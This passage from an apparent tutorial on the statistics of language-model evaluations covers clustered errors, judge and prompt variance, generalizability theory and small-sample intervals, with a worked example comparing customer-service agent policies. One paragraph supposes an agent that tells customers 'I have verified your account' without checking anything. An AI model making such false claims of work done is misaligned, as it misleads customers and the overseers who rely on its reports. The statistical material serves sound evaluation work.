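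The size of the correction varies between benchmarks. DROP is a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller grouped the questions by passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. That is a design effect of about 9, so the 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction added only about 10% to the standard error.

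Evaluators can easily overlook the correction. Mustahsan and colleagues warn against treating repeated trials as independent, but the standard-error formula in their recommended protocol assumes independence. For GPT-4o with web search on GAIA's 53 easiest questions, with 64 trials each, that formula gives a margin of 1.4 points. Their reported interval has a margin of 8.7 points, which matches a calculation from the 53 question averages. *evalci* (2026) presents a free Python library that takes the table of individual results from an evaluation tool and calculates intervals that allow for repeated answers to the same question.

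### Sixteen models on 99 problems

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much repetition helps on a real benchmark. They took the 100 most recent public problems from LeetCode, a website for programming exercises, and had 16 models from five providers write solutions in Python. Each model attempted each problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one. LeetCode's judge determined whether each program was correct. They excluded one problem because some requests for it returned no response, leaving 99 problems and 16 × 2 × 99 × 5 = 15,840 trials. The medians below are for the detailed prompt and cover the 14 models that ran under consistent settings.

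Zhou and colleagues calculated three intervals for each model. The pooled interval treats all 495 trials as independent. The interval for new problems comes from a bootstrap, a method that draws many artificial samples from the data and measures how much the score varies between them. Here each artificial sample drew 99 problems at random with replacement, and then five runs from each of those problems. The interval for the fixed set uses only the variation between runs of the same problem. The table gives the full width of each interval, from its lower to its upper end, in percentage points:

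| Model | Score | ρ | Pooled | New problems | These 99 problems | Most that repetition can narrow the interval for new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.59 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 4.4 | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 0.78 | 8.6 | 18.2 | 4.1 | 12% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.95 | 8.4 | 18.6 | 1.9 | 2% |

For the median model, the correct interval was 2.05 times as wide as the pooled interval for new problems and about half as wide for the fixed set. The design effect predicts the error for new problems well. The median ρ was 0.744, so five runs per problem give a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.744 ≈ 4, and the interval should be √4 = 2 times as wide.

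Zhou and colleagues simulated 1,000 evaluations for each of three models with known true rates. The pooled 95% interval contained the rate for new problems in only 60% to 72% of the simulations. The interval for the fixed set contained it in only 12% to 48%, because that interval isn't designed to cover the rate for new problems. An evaluator who uses the fixed-set interval to describe a model's general ability will be wrong more often than right, even if the calculation is correct.

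The median variance ceiling was 1.34, so unlimited repetition could narrow the median model's interval for new problems by only 14%. The model that benefited most could see a 23% reduction. These gains are small because, on average, a model got the same result, pass or fail, in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, and repetition can't improve the estimate for a problem whose result never changes.

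Zhou and colleagues then ranked the 16 models by score and compared each one with the next. In 12 of these 15 comparisons, the data could not show which model was better on new problems. These 12 included both comparisons among the top three models, whose scores ranged from 84.0% to 86.7%. For 15 of the 16 models, the 95% interval for the rank spanned two to four places.

Many of these comparisons would come out differently if the goal were only to measure performance on these 99 problems. For example, Qwen-Plus scored 63.6% and GPT-4.1 scored 59.6%. The published widths imply a margin of error of about 3 points for the difference on this fixed set, so the 4-point lead is real on these problems, though it may not carry over to new ones. By the same rough calculation, about nine of the 15 comparisons are settled for the fixed set, compared with three for new problems. A leaderboard could therefore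 rank most neighbouring models correctly on its own questions but still give a programmer little help in choosing between them.

One run per problem is enough to get a valid interval for new problems, because the observed differences between problems already contain both variances. However, a single run can't show how much each variance contributes. Zhou and colleagues argue that the main reason to repeat runs on this benchmark is to separate the two, because the fixed-set interval, ρ and the ceiling all require at least two runs per problem. Two or three runs gave usable but imprecise estimates. With three runs on all 99 problems, the 95% interval for a typical model's ceiling was still 0.39 wide, while the median ceiling was only 0.34 above its minimum of 1. How many repetitions are worth paying for also depends on the cost of writing new problems.

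### How far the 14% applies elsewhere

The ceiling is low partly because Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 for nearly all models, while studies that give a model many attempts at each problem commonly use 0.6 to 1.0. A higher temperature usually makes repeated runs differ more, which raises σ_w² and so the amount of variance that repetition can remove. The study did not vary the temperature. It did test a minimal prompt, and the median ceiling was similar, at 1.29.

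The figures for coding agents from Bjarnason and colleagues, described earlier, give a rough idea of how much repetition could help. At temperature 1, DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Multiplying the square of 0.015 by 500 gives σ_w² ≈ 0.11. The total variance is 0.344 × 0.656 ≈ 0.23, so σ_b² is also about 0.11. The ceiling is therefore about 2, and unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by roughly 29%. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent at temperature 0.2, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 1.35, almost exactly the LeetCode median. Both estimates are rough because each depends on a standard deviation from only ten runs. The two agents also differ in more than temperature, so temperature may not explain the whole difference between their ceilings.

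The gain from repetition also depends on the difficulty of the problems. Most of the LeetCode problems were either easy or nearly impossible for a given model, and such problems add a lot to σ_b² and almost nothing to σ_w². Repetition could add more precision on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty. If policy A's results on the company's 12 conversations usually vary from run to run, repetition will help the company more than it helped Zhou and colleagues.

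Some features of the study could make its estimates too high or too low. LeetCode rejects programs that run too slowly, and the same program may pass at one moment and fail at another, which increases σ_w² for reasons unrelated to the model. A provider that reused stored replies would lower σ_w² and make a model look more consistent than it is. Zhou and colleagues could not rule this out, though they note that only Qwen-Turbo's results were consistent enough to look like reuse. They also used every public problem from the most recent period rather than a random sample, so the interval for new problems depends on the assumption that future problems will be similar.

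### Repetition in comparisons

The ceiling applies to one policy's score. A comparison between two policies on the same conversations can gain much more from repetition, because a conversation that is hard for both affects both scores alike and largely cancels out of the difference. What remains is the variance of the difference in true rates from one conversation to another, written here as σ_d²:

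Variance of the difference = (σ_d² + (σ_wA² + σ_wB²)/R) / N

Suppose policy A's true rate is exactly 10 points below policy B's in every conversation. Then σ_d² is zero, and more repetition can keep shrinking the margin for the difference toward zero. If both policies have σ_w² = 0.175, 50 trials per conversation give a margin of about 5 points for the difference, although the margin for policy A's own rate is still 16 points. In practice, the gap will vary between conversations, and σ_d² will limit how far repetition can shrink the margin.

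Wang compared the two sources of variance for a very large number of model pairs and found that σ_d² was usually the smaller. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from running the models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the difference between two models that solve about half of the problems must reach 11 points to be statistically significant if the evaluator runs each problem once and ignores the fact that both models attempted the same problems. Either comparing results problem by problem or averaging many runs reduces this threshold to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

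The gain was largest for closely related models. One experiment compared two versions of a coding model that were trained differently from the same checkpoint, a saved state of the model. The standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that from running the models, so averaging 36 runs would cut the total error to about a quarter of its single-run value. The company's policies A and B may be similarly close if they use the same model with long and short instructions.

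These results are consistent with those of Zhou and colleagues, who could not separate most neighbouring models even though they compared them on the same problems. Their models came from different developers and had different strengths, so σ_d² was probably larger, and the low temperature left less noise for repetition to remove. Wang observed the same effect of temperature on CRUXEval, a test of whether models can predict what a program does. Most of the variance in comparisons came from randomness in the models' answers at temperature 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, while the total variance was about the same. Wang's data come entirely from tests with right and wrong answers, so it is uncertain whether safety tests such as the refund suite behave the same way.

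## Variation shared across many trials: transformations, prompts and judges

Running more conversations reduces the error from the choice of conversations, but not error that all conversations share. Suppose a judge model reads each transcript and decides whether the agent checked the customer's identity. Under policy A, the agent often asks only for an order number. One judge model counts that as a check and another doesn't, so the choice of judge raises or lowers policy A's measured rate, and running another thousand conversations wouldn't remove that shift.

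Any text that goes into every trial can have this effect, such as the grading instructions or the paragraph that tells a simulated customer how to behave. Let σ_t² be the variance between the overall rates that different reasonable wordings would give. If the company averages over N conversations and T wordings, the two choices add these amounts to the variance of the result:

| From the choice of conversations | From the choice of wordings |
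|---|---|
| σ_b² / N | σ_t² / T |

The second formula contains neither N nor the number of repetitions. With the earlier figure of σ_b² = 0.075 and an invented σ_t² of 0.004, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Conversations | Wordings | Error from conversations | Error from wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| 120 | 1 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 1,200 | 1 | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| 1,200 | 5 | 0.8 | 2.8 |

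A transformation such as "paraphrase" is only partly a shared choice, because each conversation gets its own paraphrase. If one paraphrase drops the word "urgent" and another adds it, the effects average out over many conversations. If the paraphrases have a trait in common, such as a formal tone because one model wrote them all, its effect remains however many conversations are included.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that confidence intervals that ignore shared error can become less reliable with more data. Messing had three judge models, each with five wordings of the instructions, score pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' replies. He took the average over all 15 combinations as the true value. Ordinary 95% intervals from a single judge and wording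 did reasonably well with 100 pairs, but with 2,000 pairs they contained the true value only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed the intervals without removing the error from using that judge and wording.

### Generalizability theory

Examiners had this problem long before language models. A pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, the topic and the marker. In *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory for such cases. Later studies often take their methods from Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001).

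In this theory, the object of measurement is whatever the evaluator wants to measure, here a policy. Facets are the conditions that could have been different, here the conversation, the wording and the judge. Facets have main effects, such as a judge's general strictness, and interactions, just as factors do in a factorial design. For example, conversation and judge interact if two judges agree on most conversations but disagree whenever the customer quotes an order number. Each main effect and interaction has its own variance, called a variance component.

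The work has two stages. In a generalizability study, or G study, the evaluator crosses the facets, for example by having every judge grade every transcript, and estimates the components. In a decision study, or D study, the evaluator uses those estimates to project the precision of designs that nobody has run yet. For one policy's rate, with N conversations, T wordings, J judges and R repetitions, a reduced form of the projection is:

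Variance = σ_b²/N + σ_t²/T + σ_j²/J + σ_bt²/(NT) + σ_bj²/(NJ) + σ_r²/(NTR)

Averaging divides each component by the number of its different levels, or combinations of levels, in the design. The last term, the agent's own variation between repetitions, is not divided by J because all the judges grade the same transcripts. The reduced form leaves out the interaction between wording and judge, and the judges' own variation between gradings.

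In the previous section, policy A had a variance of 0.175 within conversations. Suppose a G study splits it into 0.004 for wording, 0.005 for judge, 0.020 for conversation with wording, 0.010 for conversation with judge, and 0.136 for repetition. For the company's plan with one judge, the six terms are 0.00625, 0.0008, 0.005, 0.00033, 0.00083 and 0.00023. They add up to 0.0134, which gives a standard error of 11.6 points. The same calculation for other designs gives:

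| Conversations | Wordings | Judges | Repetitions | Trials | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 600 | 11.6 |
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 100 | 6,000 | 11.5 |
| 12 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 600 | 9.8 |
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 600 | 9.7 |
| 120 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 600 | 8.2 |
| 120 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 600 | 5.8 |

Ten times as many repetitions improve the result by a tenth of a point, while two more judges improve it by almost two points. The extra judges require no new trials because they grade transcripts the company already has. With 600 trials and one judge, 120 conversations in five wordings give a better result than 600 conversations in one wording, because at 600 conversations the single wording is a larger source of error than the conversations. *GYROval* cites a real projection by Žatuchin in which repetition also helped little, with an increase from 1 to 20 repeats raising his reliability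 coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

To estimate σ_t² from the average rate for each wording, the evaluator has to subtract the variance that interactions and repetitions produce, much as for σ_b². The resulting estimate is sometimes negative. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, sets negative estimates to zero, as is usual. When each combination has only one score, as in that study, the highest-order interaction can't be separated from chance.

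Each repetition also has to be generated anew. In the first run of the judge-model study in *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a cache returned identical copies for 99.8% of the repeated gradings, and the estimated variance component for repetition was zero.

Projections are unreliable when the estimates behind them come from only a few levels. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) crossed five models with four safety benchmarks and four scaffolds. Its generalizability coefficient, the share of the variance in the models' average scores that reflects real differences between them, was 0.25 (95% interval 0 to 0.88). The projected coefficient for 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds was 0.51, but the starting figure is so uncertain that this projection is little better than a guess.

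### Random and fixed factors

A factor is random if its levels stand for a larger set that the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about, and fixed if the evaluator cares only about those levels. To tell which, the evaluator can ask what would change if somebody else repeated the evaluation. In the essay tests analysed in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), a new test form would have new tasks and raters, so both are random. It would always contain the same two types of task, so task type is fixed.

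If a factor is fixed and the evaluator runs all its levels, its main effect drops out of the error, just as σ_b² does for a fixed suite. The company's five wordings are fixed, so it can remove σ_t²/T from its calculation. It can also remove σ_j²/J if it uses the same judge every month and only wants to see whether the rate has changed. The standard error of the original plan then falls from 11.6 to 8.7 points. But if the company tells its board that the agent skips the identity check in half of all cases, the judge's term belongs in the error, because a different judge might have given a different figure.

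Treating a random factor as fixed is a common mistake. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) call it the "fixed-effect fallacy", a term from experimental psychology, in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. Treating a fixed factor as random can make intervals too wide. Messing describes judges as fixed, because evaluators pick them deliberately, but his projection still includes a term for the differences between them. His 95% intervals contained the true value 99% to 100% of the time when he tested them against a fixed panel of judges.

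The choice matters most for agents. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests models on 89 command-line tasks, and its leaderboard calculates intervals from reruns of those tasks. Those intervals clearly separate 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. Messing reanalysed 22,198 trials of 17 models, treating the agent software around each model as a random factor, like prompt wording, and found that the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. His intervals suit a buyer who will run the model in different agent software. A company that will deploy exactly the tested setup is choosing between complete setups, so the software is fixed for that purpose.

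### Three judges on a safety benchmark

Messing's main application is AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons that checks whether models' replies cross safety lines in 12 categories such as hate speech and self-harm. He took 36 of its prompts and collected replies from four models, which left 141 replies after he dropped three. Three judge models rated each reply as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the grading instructions and eight repetitions. The variance of the overall safety score divided up as follows:

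| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between replies within a category | 20.8% |
| Reply with judge | 16.7% |
| Wording with judge | 12.4% |
| Wording alone | under 0.5% |
| Repeated grading | under 0.5% |

The three terms that involve judges make up 73%, and between 68% and 83% if any one judge is left out, so no single judge explains the result. The share for wording alone is tiny because wording affected each judge differently. Its effect therefore appears in the interaction between wording and judge, and nearly cancels out in the average over judges. With only one judge, the full effect would remain in the results.

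Messing then projected the standard error of 360 possible designs, with a baseline of one judge, one wording and one grading of each reply. Using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using three judges, five wordings and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the baseline and reduce the error by only a further 5%. At the baseline cost, using fewer replies and more judges would cut the error by 9%. A rough calculation from the published shares suggests that three judges with one wording would achieve about four fifths of the 49% reduction, at a third of the cost of using three wordings.

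The study repeated only the grading of stored replies, so it doesn't show that rerunning the tested models is useless. Three judges are also a small sample for estimating how much judges differ in general. Their average can still be wrong if all three make the same mistake, which only a comparison with human labels or known answers would reveal. MLCommons funded Messing's work.

If a judge always returns the same verdict when it regrades a transcript, it looks perfectly reliable, even if a small change to its instructions would reverse many of its verdicts. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) proposes grading the same material under several phrasings of the instructions. In simulations, this estimated the effect of phrasing correctly on average, but estimates from three phrasings were imprecise.

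### Multiple-choice questions with an answer key

Messing's second application used 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Three models answered them with four prompt wordings, three temperatures and eight repetitions. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance of the overall score, while the three terms that involve wording together made up 2.7%. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings.

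He then compared three ways of using the same number of calls. The first asked each question three times in one wording. The second asked each question once and used the saved calls for more questions. The third followed the projection, which also began with more questions and added other wordings when the questions ran out. Asking three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the projected design. The lower figure is about what one would expect if the repeats added almost nothing, because a third as many questions means √3 ≈ 1.7 times the error. The second method matched the projected design until it had used all 200 questions. It then stopped improving, while the projected design's error continued to fall, reaching half that of the second method.

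The most obvious reason the two benchmarks differ is that MMLU has an answer key, which marks every answer the same way and so avoids the largest source of error in AILuminate. The scores are also distributed differently. Judges rated 94% of the AILuminate replies as safe, so most replies hardly differ from one another, and the variance is concentrated in the few borderline cases where judges disagree. At 84% accuracy, MMLU has more than twice the total variance (0.134 against 0.056), and most of it comes from questions that a model reliably gets right or wrong.

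The percentages also depend on the design. They are shares of the final score's variance, in which the variance between replies is divided by 141 and the variance between judges by only 3. Before those divisions, the variance between judges is only about a twentieth of the variance between replies. Judges dominate the final variance because evaluators use so few of them. If the company can replace its judge with a database query for completed refunds, its suite will behave more like MMLU.

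### When a judge favours one policy

A strict judge raises the rates of policies A and B alike, so its strictness cancels out when the company compares them. The judge biases the comparison only if it is stricter with one policy than with the other. Suppose policy B, with its long instructions, tends to write "I have verified your account" without looking anything up. A judge that accepts this claim without checking it will favour B in every conversation. If such biases vary across judges with a standard deviation of 3 points for each policy, a comparison with one judge has a standard error of at least 3 × √2 ≈ 4.2 points, however many conversations the company runs.

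Anand measured this interaction with about 350,000 grades from 0 to 5. His main panel had 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) and nine judges. Because more test questions can't reduce the interaction, the generalizability coefficient has a ceiling when there is only one judge. For MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the ceiling was 0.60, below the conventional standard of 0.8. When Anand left out three judges that few evaluators would choose today, including a deliberately weak one, the ceiling rose to 0.798, and the other three question sets had ceilings above 0.8. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on which judges the evaluator considers.

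Changing the grading method helped more than adding judges. When judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each separately, the ceiling rose to 0.986 and one judge was enough. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The evaluator can cancel that bias by showing each pair in both orders.

### How much prompt wording matters

Messing's 2.7% for wording on MMLU seems to contradict *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which altered the questions of eight benchmarks in ways that kept the meaning, such as typing errors, extra spaces, quotation marks and paraphrases. These changes accounted for roughly half of the variance in whether an answer was correct for most of the six open-weight models tested, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On MMLU the share was over half. A single change altered the ranking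 of the open-weight models in 63% of cases.

Romanou and colleagues measure how often the answer to a particular question flips, while Messing measures how far the average over 200 questions moves. If a new wording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, it adds to the first measure but leaves the average unchanged. The studies also altered prompts differently. Messing used equivalent instructions, while Romanou and colleagues tested both paraphrases and changes to individual words, such as typing errors. Paraphrases were fairly harmless for most of their models too. The worst paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on the multiple-choice benchmarks by an average of 0.4 points, while the worst change to individual words lowered it by 6.5 points. A loss like that is mostly in one direction, so an evaluator should report it as an effect of misspelling rather than treat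 it as noise.

Romanou and colleagues ran each condition only once, so their figures count any variation between runs as an effect of wording, and they therefore describe them as an upper bound. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, show that including chance variation in this way can reverse a comparison between models. They measured how much two judge models' verdicts depended on the wording of the prompt, with four calls per combination. On a scale where 0 means no dependence, the simple calculation gave 0.025 for a Qwen model and 0.019 for a Gemma model. After they subtracted the part due to chance, the figures were 0.005 for Qwen and 0.018 for Gemma.

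Lowering the temperature doesn't solve this. When Feng and colleagues lowered a Qwen judge's temperature from 1 to 0, the variation between repeated calls almost vanished, but the judge's corrected dependence on wording rose almost fivefold. As in Miller's true-or-false example, a judge at temperature 0 returns its most likely answer nearly every time, so small differences between wordings turn into opposite verdicts. Repeated calls with only one wording can't reveal this.

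The share of variance due to wording also depends on what the evaluator measures. Haase and colleagues asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, running each model 100 times with each of 10 prompts. Prompts explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas a model produced. Differences between runs of the same model and prompt explained 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in the number of ideas. The 36% depends partly on the choice of prompts, because the researchers included some that were meant to raise originality, such as one that gave the model a highly creative persona.

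### Transformations that are not interchangeable

Variance due to wording is meaningful only if the wordings ask the same thing in different ways. Messing requires them to keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method the same. In his MMLU study, he excluded a fifth wording because it left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies ran on until they were cut off. If he had scored those replies as wrong, the share of variance due to wording would have risen from 2.7% to 70%, and the projection would have supported spending money on more wordings to average away the effect of a faulty prompt.

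Even when the wordings are well matched, averaging over them recovers a model's underlying ability only if their effects cancel out over the phrasings that people naturally use (Jo and Wilson, 2026, *Position*). Five paraphrases written by one model are unlikely to be a fair sample of those phrasings.

The company's five transformations don't all test the same thing. Suppose policy A skips the identity check in 30% of trials with the original wording, 32% with the paraphrase, 31% with the reordered version, 33% with misspellings and 74% in translation. The average is 40%, but no group of customers faces that rate. Adding a second language or a second paraphrase would change the average even though the agent stayed the same. The first four wordings may well be interchangeable, while the translation tests whether the agent follows its rules in another language. The company should therefore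 report the translation rate separately. If it wants one number for all its customers, it can weight each rate by the share of customers who write that way. If one in ten writes in the other language, the overall rate is about 36%.

For a safety decision, the worst case may be more useful than an average, since a thief can choose the wording. But the highest observed rate tends to overestimate the true worst case. If all five wordings had a true rate of 50% and each had 120 independent trials, the highest observed rate would be about 55% on average. The company can correct for this by running new trials of the worst wording and reporting only the new result.

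### Hierarchical models

The formulas for variance components work best when every combination has the same number of trials. Real suites have crashed trials, empty cells and conversations that belong to groups. Hierarchical models, also called multilevel models, handle these cases by estimating all the effects together. For pass-or-fail results, the model usually adds up the effects of policy, conversation, wording and judge on a logit scale, which keeps the predicted pass rate between 0% and 100%. When Messing refitted his MMLU data on this scale, wording's share of the variance rose to 6.1%, but differences between questions still dominated.

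*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents UK AISI's software for fitting such models with Bayesian methods. Its main advantage for small suites is partial pooling, which estimates each group's rate from both its own data and the other groups' data. Suppose policy A never skips the check in five trials of one conversation, but skips it 50% of the time on average across all conversations. With the variances used earlier, a simple version of the calculation estimates this conversation's skip rate at about 16% instead of 0%. After 50 trials without a skip, the estimate would be about 2%, because the conversation's own data would then carry far more weight.

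*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares these models with three simpler methods. On an agent benchmark, as the amount of data varied, their estimate of the effect of reasoning changed about a quarter as much as the estimate from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. A Bayesian model also includes uncertainty about the variance components in its results. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses this to put intervals around its reliability coefficients instead of treating the estimated variances as exact.

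Fitting these models takes more work than applying a formula. The evaluator has to choose prior distributions, which express what values are plausible before seeing the data, and check that the fitting procedure has converged. A model also cannot supply information that the design left out. With three judges, the estimated variance between judges depends noticeably on the prior, and with one judge it depends entirely on the prior.

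## How many trials a rate or a comparison needs

An evaluator can work out how many trials a result needs before running any of them. For one policy's rate and independent trials, the 95% margin is d = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

| Margin (d) | Trials if the rate is 50% | Trials if the rate is 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 | 35 |
| 5 points | 385 | 139 |
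| 2 points | 2,401 | 865 |
| 1 point | 9,604 | 3,458 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many trials. An evaluator who can't guess the rate should plan for 50%, the rate that requires the most trials. At 50%, a 2-point margin for one policy takes about as many independent trials as the company planned for all four policies together.

The company's trials are not independent, so for a claim about customers in general it has to multiply n by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and draw the additional trials from new conversations. At the earlier figures of ρ = 0.3 and m = 50 trials per conversation, the design effect is 15.7, and the company needs 385 × 15.7 ≈ 6,050 trials from 121 conversations for a 5-point margin. With 5 trials per conversation, the design effect is 2.2, and it needs only 850 trials from 170 conversations.

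This calculation needs a value of ρ from earlier data. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how well such a value predicts the error of a later evaluation. One of its benchmarks, GSM-Symbolic, generates many versions of each school maths question from a template. A small model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten versions each. A pilot on other questions gave ρ = 0.74, which implies a design effect of 7.7 for the ten-template design and intervals √7.7 ≈ 2.8 times as wide. Ordinary 95% intervals for that design contained the true score only 54% of the time. When the intervals were widened using the pilot's ρ, they contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time across the designs that reused templates.

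Qiu also tried resampling whole groups from the evaluation itself, which needs no pilot. With ten templates, the resulting intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. In a test that drew 40 programming tasks from just two code repositories, they contained it only 53% of the time, because two groups give very little information about how much groups differ. The pilot's correction also fell short for pass@16, where its intervals contained the true score only 76% of the time with ten templates.

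### Intervals for small samples

The usual interval calculates its standard error from the observed rate, which makes it unreliable when the sample is small or the rate is near 0 or 100%. Suppose policy A skips the identity check in 10% of trials in one cell, and the company runs ten trials. In 35% of such tests, it will see no skips, and the interval will have zero width and miss the true rate. In rare cases, the interval will instead lie entirely above the true rate. Overall, the "95%" interval contains the true rate only 65% of the time in this example. The interval can also include impossible values. For 2 skips in 10 trials, it runs from −5% to 45%.

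Wilson's interval avoids both problems by calculating the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. It contains every rate p for which the observed rate p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, or

|p̂ − p| ≤ z √( p(1 − p)/n ), with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

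The centre of this interval is close to the rate the company would get by adding two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to its data. For 3 successes in 10 trials, the centre is 36%, compared with the observed rate of 30%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which a count at least as low would have that probability. This guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true rate but makes the intervals wider. In the example with a true rate of 10% and ten trials, Wilson's interval contains the true rate 93% of the time and the Clopper–Pearson interval 99% of the time.

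A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible beforehand, then after x successes in n trials the rate follows a Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x) distribution, and the middle 95% of that distribution is the interval. An evaluator who accepts the prior can say that the true rate lies inside with 95% probability, a statement that a confidence interval doesn't support. All three take one line of Python:

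```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest, beta

binomtest(3, 10).proportion_ci(0.95, method="wilson")  # Wilson
binomtest(3, 10).proportion_ci(0.95, method="exact")   # Clopper–Pearson
beta(1 + 3, 1 + 7).interval(0.95)                      # Bayesian
```

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods by simulation. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual interval for large samples. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 artificial evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They counted how often each interval contained the true rate. On small samples, the usual interval and the bootstrap contained it much less often than their stated level. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Wilson's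 interval and the Bayesian one came close to the stated level at every size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either.

The simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated it with true rates that were mostly high or mostly low. The Bayesian intervals lost some accuracy but generally did no worse than the usual ones. The shortfall at 100 questions is modest and comes mostly from rates near 0 or 1. With 100 independent results and a rate near 50%, all of these methods give nearly the same interval.

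In a second simulation, questions came in groups of varying difficulty, as the company's trials do. Wilson's interval was too narrow because it treats all trials as independent, and intervals from clustered standard errors were also too narrow on small samples. Only a hierarchical Bayesian model worked at every sample size. With only 12 conversations, the company has reason to use such a model. The multiplier of 2.2 used earlier with its clustered standard error corrects part of the problem, but not the part caused by rates near 0 or 100%.

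### Three out of ten and six out of ten

Evaluators of the most capable agents often have to work with very small samples. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

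| Method | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | 2–58% | 30–90% |
| Wilson | 11–60% | 31–83% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 7–65% | 26–88% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 11–61% | 31–83% |

The success rate doubled, but the intervals overlap widely. Two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant. Fisher's exact test compares the two counts directly. If the checkpoints were equally good, the nine successes would fall at random among the 20 attempts, and a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur 37% of the time. This probability is the p-value. Evaluators usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 5%. With ten attempts each and three successes for the older checkpoint, the newer one would have needed nine successes for a significant difference.

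If the checkpoints' true rates were 30% and 60%, ten attempts with each would give a significant result only about 12% of the time, so a p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that the checkpoints are equally good. UK AISI would have needed between 40 and 50 attempts with each checkpoint to detect a difference between 30% and 60% in 80% of tests. A 95% interval for the difference, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from about −12 to +60 percentage points.

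Fisher's test is also conservative, as Bowyer and colleagues point out. With uniform priors, a Bayesian calculation gives a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint is better at this task. This figure can't be compared directly with p = 0.37 because the two measure different things. It also depends on the priors, which here assume the two rates are unrelated. An evaluator who expected two versions of one model to perform almost equally would get a lower probability.

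UK AISI had other evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. The newer checkpoint completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier checkpoint had never completed it. Counting steps can also give more information than counting completions, because an attempt that stops at step 31 then scores higher than one that stops at step 5. The April checkpoint averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. These intervals apply only to the network tested in each case, because all ten attempts in each count were made on the same network.

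### Paired differences

The company's main question is a comparison: does policy A skip the identity check less often than policy B? Both policies face the same 12 conversations, so the company can subtract one rate from the other within each conversation and analyse the 12 differences. Suppose policy A has the rates used earlier, and policy B's average is 10 points higher (all figures are percentages from 50 trials):

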